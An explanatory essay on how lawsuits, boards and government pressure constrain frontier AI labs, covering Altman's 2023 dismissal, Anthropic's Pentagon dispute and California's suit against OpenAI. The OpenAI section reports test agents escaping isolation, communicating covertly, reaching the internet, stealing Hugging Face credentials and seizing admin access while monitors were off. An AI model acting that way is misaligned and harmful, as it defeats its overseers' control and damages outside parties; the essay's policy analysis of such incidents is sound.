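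Delaware allows a company to drop PBC status if its board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power approves. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so the main obstacle would probably be the trust's four directors, who could block the proposal if they voted together. Anthropic's charter may add other requirements. At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to approve a change to the company's mission and give the attorneys general 21 days' notice first.

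Since its listing, Anthropic has faced a different kind of lawsuit, over misleading investors. People who bought shares in the offering can recover their losses if the prospectus contained an important false statement, without proving that Anthropic intended to mislead them. Investors who bought later can sue over deliberate or reckless deception. Neither group needs to own $2 million of shares to sue.

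Investor suits could punish Anthropic for lying about its safety practices or about how independent the trust is. They would do little if Anthropic openly gave up part of its mission, or if the share price rose when it did. Investors can only recover losses, and the people harmed by a dangerous model may own no shares.

In principle, Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any corporation, including Anthropic, if it abuses its powers. Anthropic's directors know that a judge would be very unlikely to dissolve a company worth more than $1 trillion for weighing its public purpose badly.

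A legislature could fill the gap by letting an attorney general enforce the public purpose of any PBC that develops frontier models. This would give the public a representative at Anthropic without turning the company into a charity. It would also let an elected official second-guess a lab's decisions, perhaps for reasons like Fisher's in Pennsylvania. Anthropic's purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit is so broad that a good lawyer could defend almost any release under it. The law would therefore work best if it named specific duties, such as giving notice before weakening the trust.

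## What did these labs do when a serious threat was made?

OpenAI changed its restructuring plan in 2025 partly because it wanted the agreement of the two attorneys general, neither of whom had sued it. Three other confrontations were less friendly. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. In early 2026, the Pentagon threatened to shut Anthropic out of military business. Later that year, state attorneys general pursued OpenAI after its AI agents attacked another company.

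These cases are more direct evidence than studies of hospitals or banks, but they are hard to interpret because each lab had other reasons to act as it did.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned that day. Investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but learned of the decision just before the public did.

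The board had full legal power to remove Altman, but the dismissal lasted only five days. By Monday morning, Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to bring Altman back under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to keep his seat. In return, Altman gave up his board seat for the time being and accepted an outside investigation.

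The employees' threat was believable because they had little to lose by carrying it out. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Staying under the old board looked more expensive, since employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the buyers were unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart.

The board had no good reply to the threat. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But if it had collapsed, its staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could supervise them. A director who cared only about the public might have given in for that reason, like the director in Weiss's example who releases an imperfect product because the alternative is worse.

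#### Other reasons the board failed

Poor communication may explain much of what happened. The board gave employees no example of what Altman had concealed. In 2024 Toner said Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If employees had heard this in November 2023, fewer might have signed the letter. Money, loyalty to Altman and pressure from colleagues probably also played a part, but nobody can say how much each mattered.

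It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or finances. It found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board that month. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how employees would react if a board dismissed an executive for a specific, documented safety violation.

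#### Would a court's order have lasted?

A private board, not a court or regulator, dismissed Altman. A court order removing an executive would meet some of the same resistance, but the court would have to give its reasons, and a ban from senior positions across the industry would prevent a rival from hiring the same person. With such a ban, Microsoft could not have offered Altman an AI team to run, so employees would have had less reason to threaten to follow him there.

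The employees could still have refused to work for his replacement or left for other labs. A regulator that wanted to remove a popular leader would need to plan for that, perhaps by naming a successor the staff would accept.

The reversal probably made later threats of dismissal less believable. A director considering removing Altman now will remember that three of the four who tried it lost their seats. OpenAI's staff do seem willing to accept smaller interventions from the nonprofit. Zico Kolter testified that nobody pushed back when his safety committee delayed two models, though a short delay doesn't threaten their jobs or shares.

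### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

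In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court's account. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

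The threat went far beyond the loss of one $200 million contract, which was worth less than four days of Anthropic's sales at its rate in the first quarter of 2026. President Trump also banned the whole government from using Anthropic, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, both have military contracts. If they had obeyed Hegseth's order literally, Anthropic might have lost the means to run its models.

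#### The two sides' arguments

The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a model whose maker might block lawful tasks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's restrictions had already blocked government users' requests more than once. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed over whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way overseas.

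Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two different laws. The courts disagreed about whether he was allowed to take these actions and why he had taken them.

| | Federal judge in San Francisco, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 2026 |
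|---|---|---|
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | To get a contract term it considered essential |
| What did the ruling do? | Struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* quotes her conclusion that this was inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation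 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The court appears not to have decided by early December.

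#### What did refusing cost?

Anthropic says in a lawsuit that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation shortly before its stock market listing. Claiming a larger loss helps its case, and outsiders can't check how much it would otherwise have sold. Its quarterly revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, and investors bought its shares in November while the dispute continued. A loss of $5 billion would be about a tenth of its estimated revenue for the year.

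Anthropic's refusal gives a rough idea of how much its leaders cared about the two limits. Refusing brought in no money directly, so *g* in the earlier formula was zero, and they should have refused only if the limits were worth more to them than the expected penalty. For example, if they had expected a 50% chance of losing $4 billion, refusing would have shown that they valued the limits at more than $2 billion. Both inputs are invented, since nobody has published what Anthropic expected in February 2026.

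Less idealistic motives could also explain Anthropic's refusal. Many employees and customers choose Anthropic because of its reputation for caution, so it might have lost staff and sales by giving in. Its lawyers may have expected to win, or its leaders may have thought Hegseth was bluffing. If its leaders really believed that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, refusing also protected the company from blame for a fatal mistake.

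Anthropic's ownership structure made it easier for the company to refuse. Amazon and Google owned large stakes but could not vote for directors, so they could not replace the board to protect their investment. But OpenAI was another possible supplier with a mission, and it has its own contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's safety committee reviewed that contract.

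#### Would Anthropic defy a safety regulator too?

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to remove a restriction that its leaders thought important. The dispute suggests that even a very large commercial threat can fail when a lab's leaders think obeying would be wrong. A regulator could face the same problem if it ordered a lab to stop work while the lab's leaders believed that a more reckless rival would take the lead. But a safety regulator would usually want a lab to add a restriction, which would fit the lab's mission, so the dispute doesn't suggest that Anthropic would ignore a fine for skipping a safety test.

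Anthropic behaved very differently in June 2026 than it had in February, though its leaders and the administration were the same. It switched off two models for everyone, which was more than the Commerce Department's export order required.

Anthropic may have responded differently partly because the export directive was a government order, whereas Hegseth had first asked for a change to a contract, which a company can normally refuse. Switching off the models also didn't require Anthropic to help with anything it considered wrong. Its leaders may also have become more careful after months of conflict with the government. A legally binding order to halt therefore seems more likely to produce compliance than a threat to take business elsewhere, although two incidents can't establish that.

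### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They were supposed to work separately in isolated environments, but they found ways to communicate and reached the internet.

Not For Private Gain reports that around 700 agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in the attack on Hugging Face. They stole the company's internal credentials and copied some of its private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's automated monitors, which read its models' reasoning, had not been running on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public.

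The threat of punishment didn't prevent this, even though SB 53 had been in force for six months and California's general business laws for decades. But the employees involved may never have weighed a penalty against the benefits of continuing. A team noticed the agents' messages as early as May but didn't understand them. A fine can't make people respond to a danger they don't recognize, though a larger one might have given OpenAI more reason to switch on its monitors and investigate the warning signs.

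#### What changed before California sued

OpenAI made its main public changes in August, almost three months before California went to court.

| Date in 2026 | What the authorities or campaigners did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | | Disclosed that its models had carried out the attack |
| About August 4 | 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence | |
| August 18 | | Announced new safeguards and slowed some training |
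| August 24 | Alabama announced a subpoena | |
| August 28 | | Restarted its largest training run |
| Early September | News of California's investigation appeared | |
| November 12 | Advocacy groups sued five AI companies | |
| November 16 | California sued | Said the suit singled it out |

The August measures included tighter isolation for tests, less access to networks and tools, and more monitoring. OpenAI also promised to update its Preparedness Framework. It had preliminarily found that Astra, the model it was training, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Not For Private Gain welcomed the changes but criticized their timing, because the framework called for an update before any model reached that level and OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025.

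The attorneys general may deserve some of the credit. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) describes their letter, which Iowa's Brenna Bird led. It reached OpenAI about two weeks before the changes. It demanded that the company keep its records, and any lawyer would have read it as a sign that lawsuits might follow. But that timing doesn't show that the letter caused the changes, and OpenAI had several other reasons to make them:

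- The agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, so weak isolation was a danger to the company itself.
- Business customers could have taken their business elsewhere.
- Its own framework called for stronger safeguards once a model approached the critical level.
- Many employees presumably wanted to prevent another attack.

OpenAI would probably have strengthened its test environments even if no attorney general had written to it. It is harder to tell whether it would have accepted a costly delay. It restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing the new measures, so the delay may have cost it very little. The same may be true of Anthropic's postponed training run.

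The later investigations are harder to connect with any change. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena six days after the August measures. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026), so OpenAI may have been under pressure from him well before the public heard of his investigation. His lawsuit was less than three weeks old in early December, too recent to judge its effect.

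#### What Bonta wants from the court

Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. In his complaint, which the California Department of Justice filed in San Francisco, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

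OpenAI is the only company California has sued over the Hugging Face hack, but the state named both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. It wants several remedies, including the surrender of profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

| Remedy | What it could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
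| Injunction | Make OpenAI change how it tests and monitors models | A judge has to decide which safeguards are good enough |
| Abatement | Make OpenAI remove a continuing danger to the public | Bonta must prove that the testing is a public nuisance |
| Civil penalties | Fine OpenAI up to $2,500 for each unfair business practice | The total depends on how the court counts violations |
| Surrender of profits | Take away what OpenAI earned from the practices | Unreleased models had not yet earned anything |

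At $2,500 each, 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI only $200,000. The total would be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading patients and doctors about pelvic implants, or $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation, it would take 320,000 violations to reach the $800 million fine needed in the earlier example of a skipped safety test.

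An injunction could require OpenAI to isolate its tests, keep its monitors running or stop an experiment when agents behave suspiciously. If OpenAI disobeyed, the judge could order a halt, which would probably worry its leaders more than a fine of a few hundred million dollars.

Naming the Foundation could help enforce an order, because the Foundation has power over the company. But financial penalties could shrink the charity that Bonta supervises. A judge could limit the damage by imposing any financial penalty on the company and directing any oversight order at the Foundation, although the Foundation would still bear its share of the penalty as an owner.

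#### Why didn't California rely on SB 53?

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta doesn't appear to have explained why, but the text of SB 53 suggests several reasons.

An analysis for the California State Assembly sets out a duty to report a loss of control, but that duty did not apply because nobody died or was injured. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reports that, a week before the final vote, legislators also narrowed the duty to report tampering with a model's code so that it covered only cases of injury or death.

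Another kind of reportable incident is a closer match. A lab must report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It doesn't have to report behavior that a test was designed to bring out. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test was supposed to produce hacking, and Bonta could reply that the company had not asked its agents to attack another business. A court could fine OpenAI for failing to report only if Bonta won both that argument and one about catastrophic risk.

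Bonta would face similar trouble if he accused OpenAI of breaking its framework or making false statements. The framework has limited coverage of internal models, and SB 53 has a good-faith exception for false statements. Under the unfair competition law, however, he generally needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people.

Another likely reason is that SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change its practices. Bonta might still use a breach of SB 53 to support his case, since the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws.

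Relying on older laws weakens deterrence. Labs could read SB 53 before the attack and learn what it required, but they could not know whether a court would treat careless AI testing as a public nuisance, and no judge has ruled on that yet. Nuisance cases can also take many years. Local governments in California sued paint companies over lead paint in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019.

#### OpenAI's reply

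OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and developed a way to detect when agents stray from their instructions or goals.

The complaint about being singled out has some basis. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and companies owned by SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at an Australian government health database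 and the Philadelphia police, among others. The groups want court orders rather than fines.

Suing one lab first could warn the others. But if they conclude that California will sue only after an attack as large as this one, they have little reason to change. The lawsuit could even help them, because only OpenAI would have to spend time on stronger safeguards.

OpenAI and California also disagree about how much the company has disclosed. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

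If the complaint is accurate, the threat of punishment may have made OpenAI both more careful and more secretive. Arlen's theory predicts this, because each incident a company describes to an investigator could become another violation. But OpenAI had already told the state about more than 80 losses of control, and it let the outside evaluator METR investigate the attack, so it probably wasn't only trying to hide evidence.

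### How much can three cases prove?

These cases involve only two labs, and neither faced a safety regulator enforcing a clear rule with a known penalty. California's suit comes closest, but no judge has ruled on it. We also can't compare the two labs with Google, Meta or xAI under the same threats. If Google had refused the same Pentagon demand, Anthropic's unusual ownership would seem less important.

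Looking only at well-known disputes also makes labs seem more defiant than they are. When a threat works immediately, there may be no lawsuit and little news coverage. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request attracted less attention than Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, though it may be a better example of deterrence. Labs probably also drop some plans before any official hears about them.

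Much of the evidence comes from parties with something to gain. Anthropic reported its own lost business, Bonta described how OpenAI treated his investigators, and the new OpenAI board commissioned the review of Altman's dismissal. The courts may test some of these accounts, but they will have less reason to ask why the labs' leaders acted as they did.

The labs have also changed since these threats. OpenAI had about 770 employees and capped profits when its board dismissed Altman, and investors have since valued it at $852 billion. Anthropic had no public shareholders when it refused the Pentagon's terms. It has them now, and although its founders can still outvote them, a falling share price and the threat of investor lawsuits might make the same refusal harder.
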